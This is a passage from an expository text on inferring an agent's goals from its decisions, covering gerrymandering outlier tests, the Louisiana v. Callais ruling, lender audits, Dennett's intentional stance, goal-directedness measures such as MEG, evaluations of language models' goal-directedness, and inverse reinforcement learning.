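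The legislature's 17 seats, or 68 percent, equaled the most lopsided of the compact maps. Chen and Rodden concluded that they could not prove a deliberate gerrymander. In 250 further runs of the sprawling version, 17 was among the most common results. Whether the legislature's map looks unusual therefore depends on which neutral process it is compared with.

The baseline also varies from state to state. New Jersey's Democrats are spread more evenly, and they had a slight advantage in the simulations. A map with a 10 percent Republican bias would therefore be stronger evidence of manipulation in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, where geography already favors Republicans.

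Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, repeated the exercise for the maps that states adopted after the 2020 census, building each state's own rules into the simulations. They estimated that Democrats would need 51.1 percent of the national vote to win half the House under the real maps, and 50.9 percent under the neutral ones. Still, in 20 of the 44 states that redrew their lines, the real map differed from its baseline by a statistically significant amount. Not all of those maps came from partisan politicians. Michigan's came from a commission and favored Democrats relative to the baseline. Michigan law requires maps to be fair to both parties, and the simulations did not directly include that rule, so the commission could have departed from the baseline by obeying the law. Kenny and colleagues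 say they measure partisan effects and cannot necessarily identify intent.

### A test that starts from the real map

To call an electoral map a one-in-a-thousand result, an analyst needs a fair sample of the possible maps, which are too numerous to list. Many simulation programs produce some maps more often than others, in ways that nobody has fully worked out. A random walk is a more principled approach. It repeatedly makes small random changes to a map until the result no longer depends on the starting map. Mathematicians call reaching that point "mixing", and nobody knows how long it takes for electoral maps. Several districts in Pennsylvania's map were still roughly where they had started after about 1.1 trillion steps.

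*Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) presents a four-step test that avoids this problem.

1. Start from the map that the state adopted and score its partisan bias.
2. Pick a random precinct on the border between two districts and move it to the other district, if the new map still satisfies the constraints on population, shape and so on.
3. Score the new map.
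4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then find the fraction *e* of maps on the walk, counting the original, that are at least as biased as the original.

The p-value is √(2*e*), an upper bound on the chance of getting a fraction as small as *e* if the adopted map were drawn at random from all the legal maps.

One of the scores they used is the difference between a party's median and mean share of the vote across districts. Suppose a party wins 80 percent of the vote in one district and 45 percent in each of four others. Its mean share is 52 percent, but its median share is 45 percent, and it loses four of the five seats. The 7-point gap measures how much the district lines disadvantage the party.

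Pegden (2017) gives real values in *Pennsylvania's Congressional districting is an outlier*, an expert report for people challenging the state's 2011 map. In the first run, *e* was 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so about six in every ten billion maps on the walk were as biased as the original. The square root of 2*e* is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, so a random legal map would look this extreme at most once in about 29,000 tries.

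### Why the walk need not reach every map

The proof is easiest to follow when the original map is the single most biased one on a walk of *k* steps. Let *p* be the chance that the first map is the most biased when the walk starts from a random legal map. The walk is designed so that if the first map is a random draw, every later map is one too. It is also reversible, so any sequence of maps is as likely to occur backward as forward.

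A map in the middle of a walk therefore starts two shorter walks, one forward in time and one backward. Suppose a particular map has a chance *q* of being the most biased on a *k*-step walk that starts from it. Its chance of being the most biased on each of the two shorter walks is at least *q*, so its chance of being the most biased on both is at least *q*². The average of *q* over all maps is *p*, so the average of *q*² is at least *p*². Each of the *k* + 1 positions on the walk thus has a chance of at least *p*² of holding the single most biased map.

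But a walk can have only one such map, so these chances add up to no more than 1. Therefore (*k* + 1)*p*² ≤ 1, and *p* is at most 1/√(*k* + 1). The same argument gives a bound of √(2*e*) when a few other maps on the walk are as biased as the original. The argument doesn't require the walk to visit a representative set of maps, so it works even if the legal maps fall into separate clusters and the walk can't move between them.

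This generality requires the square root, which makes the p-value much larger. If the maps on the walk had been independent random draws, Pegden's *e* would have supported a p-value of about 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly 60,000 times smaller than the one the test gives. Chikina and colleagues showed that no test of this kind that is valid for every possible walk can do much better than the square root. The test also cannot estimate how many seats each party would win under a typical map, because it never obtains a sample of typical maps.

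### Pennsylvania's 2011 map

In 2012, Democratic candidates for Congress in Pennsylvania received 50.2 percent of the vote and won 5 of the 18 seats. Chikina and her co-authors tested the map under several definitions of a legal map and got p-values from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. For the court case, Pegden made eight runs that varied the limit on population differences and the measure of compactness. Some runs also kept counties whole wherever the real map had done so, and some froze a majority-minority district in case the legislature had drawn it to comply with the Voting Rights Act. The p-values for partisan bias ranged from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The court ruled in 2018 that the map was an unconstitutional gerrymander, as Clark, Glenn and colleagues note in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025).

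Pegden told the court that political geography could not possibly explain the result, which is right in a narrow sense. Every map on the walk has the same voters in the same places, so geography may tilt all of them toward one party, but it cannot explain why the adopted map is so much more tilted than its close neighbors. A bias that disappears after small random changes looks like the result of careful drawing.

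The p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that Pennsylvania chose its map at random, which no legislature does. Inferring a partisan motive also requires assuming that mapmakers with other aims would rarely produce such a fragile, lopsided map. Pegden's extra runs support this assumption for two of those aims, preserving counties and protecting one district, but they don't cover every lawful aim a legislature might have, such as keeping particular incumbents safe.

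The original p-value also mixes two quantities, how unusual the map is and how sure the analyst can be of it. *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (Chikina, Frieze and colleagues, 2019) separates them by running *m* separate walks from the same map. A map is an (ε, α)-outlier if it belongs to the fraction α of legal maps most likely to rank among the most biased fraction ε on their own walks. If a map is not such an outlier, the chance that it ranks that high on all *m* walks is at most (2ε/α)^(*m*/2). For example, if a map is in the most biased millionth on each of ten walks, the analyst can say that it is among the 0.1 percent of legal maps most likely to rank that high. The chance that a map outside that group would get the same result is at most (0.002)⁵, or about 3 in 100 trillion.

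### Gerrymanders that pass

A test that almost never flags a neutral map may still miss many biased ones. To measure how many the 2019 version misses, Clark and colleagues generated deliberately gerrymandered maps of North Carolina. Their program changed maps at random, favoring changes that increased a chosen measure of bias. They then sampled maps from the resulting collections and ran the test on them using the same measure.

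| Measure of bias | Share of biased maps detected |
|---|---|
| Partisan Gini (asymmetry between the parties, averaged over all vote shares) | 98% |
| Efficiency gap (difference in wasted votes) | 76% |
| Mean-median difference | 62% |
| Number of safe seats | 10% |
| Partisan bias (extra seats at a given vote share) | 0.5% |

The test falsely flagged 2 percent of the maps from the neutral collections when the measure was the efficiency gap, and none with any other measure.

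The two measures at the bottom depend on whole seats, and moving one precinct rarely changes who wins a seat. Nearly every map on a short walk therefore gets the same score as the original, so the original cannot stand out. This is a problem because the purpose of a gerrymander is to win seats. Chikina and her co-authors anticipated this and chose measures that respond to small changes. But a mapmaker who knows the test could pass it by finding a map whose advantage survives small changes.

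A pass is therefore weak evidence that a map is neutral. On the mean-median difference, a biased map passes 38 percent of the time and a neutral map almost always passes, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.38. For safe seats the ratio is about 0.9, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a pass.

### Deciding what counts as neutral

In *Models, Race, and the Law*, Duchin and Spencer (2021) object to how some scholars choose the baseline. They were replying to an article by Jowei Chen, who co-wrote the Florida study, and Nicholas Stephanopoulos. Chen and Stephanopoulos had simulated state legislative maps in 19 states without using race, and had counted the districts in each map where minority voters had a real opportunity to elect their preferred candidate. They described a state as overrepresenting minority voters if its actual map had more of these districts than the median simulated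 map, and as underrepresenting them if it had fewer.

Duchin and Spencer reply that a program that doesn't use race can still reproduce the effects of racism, because past discrimination helped segregate the neighborhoods it divides into districts. Districts that elect a single winner also tend to underrepresent any minority. If the lines are random, a group with a quarter of the population will often control no district. Someone who treats the median of such maps as fair accepts both effects as natural. Race-blind lines can hide the history of a neighborhood, much as controlling for the loan officer's "high risk" mark hid his bias.

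Duchin and Spencer also found that the measurements were unstable. Chen and Stephanopoulos counted 46 opportunity districts among the 150 in the Texas House. Duchin and Spencer got counts from 34 to 51 for the same map by changing four settings in the statistical procedure that estimates how each racial group votes. Comparing a real map with a baseline means little if the map's own score can vary that much.

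Duchin and Spencer think a large collection of simulated maps is good for finding the normal range, and Duchin's research group developed one of the main simulation algorithms. They think a map far outside that range probably reflects some intention that the simulation left out. This seems the right way to read an outlier. An auditor can conclude that her list of the mapmaker's aims is incomplete, but she still has to find out which aim is missing.

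### Two targets that produce the same map

The missing aim is hardest to identify when two possible aims call for nearly the same district lines. This problem is central to *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided 6–3 on April 29, 2026.

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. After the 2020 census, the state drew six congressional districts, one with a Black majority. A federal judge found that this map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which protects the equal opportunity of racial groups to elect representatives. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters sued, calling the new map a racial gerrymander. The Supreme Court agreed with them. Louisiana had openly said that it drew the new district to be more than half Black, so the Court did not have to infer the state's purpose.

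To decide whether the law had required that district, the justices also had to say what would have made the first map illegal. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that Section 2 imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel later borrowed this standard for hiring. Alito's example uses the state's own criteria as the neutral baseline. If those criteria yield many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting them all, the inference of a racial motive is strong.

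But since 2019, federal courts have had to treat partisan advantage as a permissible aim. Where most Black voters are Democrats, a map that weakens Democrats will usually weaken Black voters too. The majority therefore requires challengers to "disentangle race from politics". They can do so with a map, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's lawful goals, including its partisan ones, as well as the real map does and produces greater racial balance. If either motive could explain the lines, the challengers lose. The majority considers this burden reasonable because experts can now generate millions of maps and would find a suitable one if it existed.

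Justice Elena Kagan's dissent describes a case in which no alternative map could include a majority-Black district and still meet the state's goal. A round district in the middle of a state is 90 percent Black and votes Democratic. The five districts around it are 90 percent White and vote Republican. The legislature cuts the round district into six slices, attaches each slice to a mostly White district, and explains that it wanted six safe Republican seats. A majority-Black district would make one of those seats Democratic.

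A legislature that hated Black voters and one that cared only about seats would cut the circle the same way, so the likelihood ratio between the two motives is 1, and simulating more maps will not change it. The justices disagree about who should lose in that situation. The majority puts the burden on the challengers. Kagan argues that Congress settled the matter in 1982, when it amended Section 2 to depend on results so that voters would not have to prove a motive. The majority's alternative-map test is worst at detecting motives where race and party coincide most closely, because a racist legislature there can always cite its partisan goals.

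A record can show whether a mapmaker was targeting race or party only where the two targets would require different district lines. Suppose a mapmaker removes 12 precincts from a district, choosing among 24 that are equally Democratic and equally convenient to move. Half of the 24 are mostly Black and half are mostly White. A mapmaker interested only in party would have no reason to prefer either kind. If the mapmaker chose at random, without regard to race, the chance that all 12 removed precincts would be mostly Black is 1 in 2,704,156. Real precincts are never this well matched, and the state can usually offer another reason for the choice.

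The majority also suggests looking at elections where Black and White voters favor different candidates within the same party. A preference for that party could not explain district lines that hurt only one group. Kagan answers that the state could then say it was protecting an incumbent whom the other group favored. Each additional lawful goal that the state may claim after the fact makes it harder to isolate race as the explanation.

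### Simulated lenders

An auditor could build the same kind of baseline for a lender if she had a log of each case that included later repayments. She would train, say, 1,000 models on past loans to predict repayment, varying the sample of loans and the type of model, and keep the ones that predict about as well as the best. Each model would then approve every applicant whose expected repayments made the loan profitable. The spread of approvals for group B across these simulated lenders is the baseline for a lender that maximizes only repayment.

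In the steering lender's pool, 600 people from each group have good scores, so the simulated lenders might approve between 570 and 630 people from B. The real lender approved only 420, far below that range. In the cutoff lender's pool, only 420 people from B have good scores, so the simulated lenders might approve between 390 and 450, and the real lender's total would fall within that range. The two lenders' totals are indistinguishable on their own, but each now has a different baseline.

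The random walk used for electoral maps would work badly here. Suppose the auditor starts from the cutoff lender's 1,020 approvals and repeatedly swaps a random approved applicant with a random refused one, as long as total expected repayment stays within 1 percent of the original. About 59 percent of the approved applicants are from A, and about 59 percent of the refused ones are from B. Random swaps will therefore tend to shrink the gap, and the real list will probably be among the most lopsided on the walk. The test would flag the lender even though it never uses an applicant's group. The lender picked the applicants with the best scores, who in its pool came mostly from A, rather than picking at random from the acceptable lists. This is why the simulated lenders have to maximize repayment themselves.

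For the repayment lender, whether 420 approvals from B is typical depends on which variables the auditor lets the simulated lenders use. It may be typical if they use the default rate at each applicant's college. Without that variable, they might approve between 450 and 500, which would make the real lender an outlier. The difference would show that the college variable affects approvals, but not whether the lender included it to predict defaults or to keep B out. The log also omits repayment for refused applicants, so if the lender has turned away good applicants from B for years, the simulated lenders would be trained on few examples of such people repaying.

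A lender that wants a gap can also stay inside the baseline. If many models predict repayment equally well and approve anywhere from 390 to 450 people from B, the lender can choose the one that approves 390 without losing accuracy. One such choice proves little, because a lender with no interest in the gap would land in the lowest tenth of the range one time in ten. If the lender retrained its model every year and each year's choice was independent of the last, it would land there five years in a row by chance only once in 100,000 cases. But a lender that always used the same type of model out of habit would not be making independent choices, and it could produce the same streak without caring about B.

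## Calling a system goal-directed when goals predict it best

An auditor can assume that the system has the suspected target and check how well that assumption predicts the record, instead of simulating a process that lacks the target. According to one influential view in philosophy, having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore its makeup and assume it will work as designed. For instance, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

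Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A typical chess position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can ignore the rest without knowing anything about its code.

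Dennett calls something an intentional system if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behavior, and he claims that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires. He argues that this doesn't make everything an intentional system. A lectern stays put, as it would if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted above all to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and made up the desire to match. With people, animals and complicated machines, the strategy yields predictions that we didn't already have and often couldn't get by any other practical method. An auditor who reads a lender's log and concludes that the lender wanted exactly those approvals has also made up a desire to match what she already knew. To test a proposed goal, she needs to predict decisions that she didn't use to choose it.

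Dennett argues that goals capture something real about behavior, even for observers who can predict it without them. He imagines Martians who can predict people particle by particle. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, he writes, but "the facts about the success or failure of the stance" are objective.

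He accepts that two interpretations may predict someone's behavior about equally well, and better than any others. The log of the sphere-visiting agent is an example, since it fitted two goals about equally well.

Predicting a system by its goals also doesn't show where the goals came from. Dennett applies the strategy both to chess programs and to clams, which nobody designed. At best, the strategy helps an auditor decide whether a system has a goal, and she needs other evidence to decide whether that goal was designed or emergent.

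### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent description names something the system optimizes.

They illustrate the difference with three of Dennett's examples. One could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and the desire doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". For a game-playing program, they use the policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge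 list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Like the frozen repayment lender, the network has the form of a fixed rule, since it maps positions to moves, but the goal is still the more useful description.

To compare the descriptions, Orseau and his co-authors build two mixtures of models. The device mixture averages the predictions of many input-output rules. The agent mixture averages the predictions of many goal-seekers, each of which takes a best action for its goal most of the time and makes an error with some probability ε. If *M*_d and *M*_g are the probabilities that the device and agent mixtures assign to the observed outputs, and the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

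*P*(agent | record) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

The ratio *M*_g/*M*_d is a likelihood ratio. "The system is an agent" is a composite hypothesis, like "the lender steers", because it covers many goals and error rates. The mixture weights these goals and error rates in advance, so the hypothesis as a whole makes definite predictions.

The test used a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its own last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which makes 24 possible contexts. The device mixture learns these reactions from the triangle's moves. The first time a context comes up, the mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time that context comes up, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

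The results are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction. Each difference of 1 multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random movement | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Running in circles favors a device by a factor of nearly 300 million, and heading straight for a balloon favors an agent by a factor of about 940. A roundabout route to the balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still favors an agent more strongly than the direct route does, because the balloon was hard to reach and getting there at all was good evidence of trying.

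The other two results are less informative than they look. The agent mixture contained only the four balloon goals, so the calculation did not test whether wanting to avoid walls is a good description of the wall-following triangle. For the random path, the calculation gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, but this only compares two mixtures that both describe the path poorly. A model that gave every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6 over the 100 steps, better than either mixture.

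In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device mixture scored 64.5, while an agent mixture that assumed a constant goal scored 92.1, which strongly favors a device. Allowing the agent to switch goals with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t* improved its score for the same path to 30.3, which strongly favors an agent. Similarly, a lender might pursue loan volume for a year and then switch to profit margins, and an auditor who assumed a constant target could conclude that the lender had no target.

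The steering lender is a borderline case like the thermostat. Suppose the log lists its 600 well-qualified applicants from group B in order of arrival, and shows 420 approvals followed by 180 refusals. A device that uses only each applicant's group and whether the score is above 660 can do no better than assign everyone a 70 percent chance of approval, for a negative log-likelihood of about 367. An agent that aims for exactly 420 approvals predicts every decision. However, a device with a counter that refuses everyone after the 420th approval also predicts every decision, and is about as simple as the agent.

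The comparison also depends on how the observer penalizes complexity. Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight. But a long enough program can contain a planner, so some device can imitate any agent with only a fixed extra penalty. The agent description's advantage can never exceed that penalty, however long the record becomes. They suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. Agent descriptions are not penalized for the time their planning takes, however, so everything may then start to look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on complicated goals to offset this. They call the final probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

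### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome.

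The method has to allow for incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. It therefore considers every average level of utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, it takes the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level, which avoids assuming anything else about how the system behaves. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

MEG_*U*(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (ln π′(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))].

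Here π is the system's actual policy, π′ is one of the maximum-randomness policies for the utility function *U*, *d* is the decision the system makes after observing *s*, and *n* is the number of options it had. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

The standard example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With a single decision, the maximum-randomness policies give each option a probability proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is the option's expected utility and β measures how consistently the mouse pursues utility. When β is ln 2, the two options have weights of 2 and 1/2, so their predicted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, matching the mouse's behavior. The average log-probability of its moves is then 0.8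 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The score is the difference between this and the log-probability under random guessing, ln(1/2) or about −0.69, which gives 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The score is an average log-likelihood ratio, so small scores can add up to strong evidence over many trials. Over 50 independent trials, the 80 percent mouse would typically produce a likelihood ratio of more than 10,000 in favor of cheese-seeking over random movement. The units of utility don't matter, because if the cheese were worth twice as much, halving β would give the same predictions.

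A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The method allows β to be negative because the score measures how hard it is to explain the mouse's results as an accident, and never getting the cheese is as hard to explain that way as always getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than random. An auditor would need that sign to distinguish a lender that pushes a group's approvals up from one that holds them down.

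If a system cannot affect a quantity, its score for that quantity is 0. Every policy then achieves the same result, and the most random of them is a uniform guess, which is also the baseline for the score.

The auditor also has to leave the system's own actions out of the candidate goals. Otherwise, she could repeat the lectern mistake by inventing a utility function that rewards each action the system took, and any system that doesn't behave randomly would get the maximum score. For the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would be uninformative. In the lending case, repayments and losses are acceptable candidates because they are consequences of the decisions. Approvals are harder because approving a loan is the lender's own action. The auditor could use the total number of approvals from group B, which many different sets of decisions would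 produce, but not a utility function that depends on which applicants get loans.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the distant one. For example, if loan decisions affect a bank's annual profit only through repayments, an auditor who suspects that the bank is maximizing profit can look at repayments instead of waiting for the accounts. But she can't tell from the scores whether repayment is the bank's final goal or a means to another goal.

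### When the best predictor is not the design objective

An auditor who doesn't know what a system might be pursuing can search for the utility function with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy for each size. When they used the reward they had specified, the score fell from 37.8 for one square to 18.9 for four, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The best utility function their search found scored between 32 and 36 for every goal size. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the larger goals the researchers had specified.

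An outsider who inferred the narrower goal from the agent's behavior might mistake designed optimization for emergent optimization, concluding that the agent had developed its own goal when it was following the best route to the goal it had been given. Many reward functions can fit the same behavior, which is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning.

Computing MEG also requires more than a behavioral record. A log can show the system's actual choices, but the auditor has to know what other choices would have led to, which normally means running other policies in the same environment. To audit a lender, for example, she would need to know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

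The score applies only to the conditions under which the system operated. If the applicant pool never changed, the cutoff lender would approve 420 people from B every time and score as high for that total as the steering lender. A low score is also inconclusive, because the auditor may not have thought to measure what the system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing how behavior changes under intervention, as in a causal definition of agents, to separate real goals from ones that happen to predict well in one setting.

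Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, generate many random reward functions rather than choosing a single goal. They find near-optimal policies for these functions and ask how much more likely a given policy is to come from this process than from picking policies at random. They also compare ordinary rewards with sparse ones, which give reward in only a few states and so require an agent to look further ahead. In small artificial problems, one useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. When Xu and Rivera extended the idea to a language model, their classifier used the model's internal activations, which an auditor with only behavioral records cannot see.

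### Failing and not trying

A system that fails to achieve something may be bad at it or may not be pursuing it. MEG gives a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (attainable result − random result).

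A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. For example, if random choices would produce a tower 15 centimeters high and a model's abilities should allow 19, a model that builds one of 18 scores 3/4. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds as high as its abilities allow.

The researchers gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading contained random error, so accuracy required repeated measurements. To find out how well the model could do, the researchers first asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. They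 took this builder's average result as the result the model could attain.

In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first by writing a plan and then by moving the blocks, while the environment sometimes changed their actions or inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. A final task combined planning and building with the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now several generations old. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not, and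 built worse towers than it could have.

Getting worse in long conversations doesn't fully explain the models' scores. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Differences in ability didn't explain the scores either. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement.

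The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. If a developer trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, the model might stop measuring for that reason, and its low score would indicate a competing goal rather than the absence of one. The method also requires black-box access, since the auditor has to test each ability separately, and it works best for tasks that divide naturally into parts. A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changes the environment, gives agents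 several goals at once, and combines these behavioral tests with an examination of the models' internal states.

### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that these methods cannot measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main objection is about granularity, or how finely a goal is described. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One can always add a condition to a goal and get a different goal that fits the same behavior. The steering lender could likewise be holding down approvals for group B, for certain neighborhoods where most of group B lives, or for B's applicants only until the end of the year.

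Defenders can reply that many of these descriptions make different predictions in some cases. If someone moves the cheese to another grid or replaces it with a fresh piece, a mouse that wanted the original piece should behave differently from one that wanted any cheese. The steering lender's treatment of B's applicants from other neighborhoods would also help distinguish between descriptions of its goal. If the log contains no such cases, the descriptions fit it equally well, and the auditor should report that. She could use the simplest description for convenience, but its simplicity wouldn't show that it gives the true goal.

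She may not need the most detailed description anyway. She can predict that the lender will keep turning away qualified people from B next month without knowing whether the policy will end in December, though that matters a great deal if she has to predict next January.

Rajcic and Søgaard also offer cases in which seeking a goal looks the same as acting at random. If the grid has no cheese, no route is better than any other, so every mouse is equally good at pursuing cheese. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that the behavioral definition is too permissive here, although they accept that the zero score for quantities a system cannot affect may deal with some of these cases. Every policy achieves the same result in both cases, so MEG is 0, as it is for a quantity unconnected to the mouse. This seems right, since behavior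 is not evidence of a goal when any other behavior would have done equally well.

They conclude more broadly that a score describes the fit between a system and the formal model an observer has chosen, rather than a property of the system alone. Dennett could accept much of this. The observer chooses the stance, the candidate goals and the quantities to measure, but how well those goals then predict the behavior is a fact anyone can check. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the scores as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the methods only where they fit. An auditor would therefore report which goals she compared along with the score.

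### Several agents at once

The objection about interacting agents is harder to answer. MEG models one decision-maker in an environment that has no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice in a grid with one piece of cheese. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they move at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer trying to infer the first mouse's goal has the same problem.

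Game theory can handle such loops, but it requires assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating or competing and what each knows about the other. The amount of calculation also grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

A defender of the score could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings, as long as the second mouse's way of behaving stays fixed. If the record shows moves in sequence, the loop also disappears, because each mouse can respond only to moves the other has already made. This approach works for a lender whose competitors rarely change their terms. If they adjust their offers daily in response to the lender's decisions, a goal that predicts its approvals well this month may predict them poorly next month, even though the lender is still pursuing the same target.

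## Recovering the target by inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches a whole family of reward functions for one that accounts for the record, while goal-directedness scores rate only the goals an auditor has thought to try. IRL assumes that a lender has a goal, and the argument for it is that an auditor can infer that goal from enough of the lender's trade-offs. If the lender passes up a safe small loan for a risky large one, it must place some value on loan size, and its choices between other applicants will narrow down how much.

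### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In its simplest form, an observer has to find a system's reward function. She knows every situation the system can face, how each action changes the situation, the discount factor, and the system's complete policy. She assumes the policy is optimal, meaning no other policy would collect more discounted reward.

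A candidate reward passes if no single departure from the policy would pay. The observer works out the total discounted reward the system can expect from each situation if it follows its policy. She then checks whether it could do better by taking some other action once and returning to the policy afterwards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the test for rewards that depend only on the situation as

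(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*.

Here *R* lists the reward in each situation, *P*_π and *P*_a contain the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the policy and under action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying *R* by (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹ sums the discounted future rewards.

These inequalities are linear, so the rewards that satisfy them form a flat-sided region, usually with infinitely many members. To choose among them, Ng and Russell took the reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives by the widest margin, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). That is a reasonable convention, but a system's real target may favor its policy only slightly.

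Someone who only wants to copy the system can ignore the problem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, without recovering that function. This isn't enough for an auditor, who wants to know what the lender is pursuing, partly so that she can predict what it will do when conditions change.

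### Fitting a reward to imperfect choices

Strict optimality is a poor assumption for real records, because a single careless refusal of a good applicant would rule out repayment as the lender's target. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) allowed for mistakes by assuming that an agent is more likely to choose better options but doesn't always choose the best one. They developed the method to model taxi drivers' routes.

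1. Describe each possible route by its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns.
2. Give each feature a weight. The reward for a route is the weighted sum of its features, θ·*f*.
3. Assume that drivers choose a route with probability e^(θ·*f*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of e^(θ·*f*) over all the available routes.
4. Compare the features of the real routes with the average features the model predicts. If drivers used more interstate than predicted, raise its weight. Repeat until the two match.

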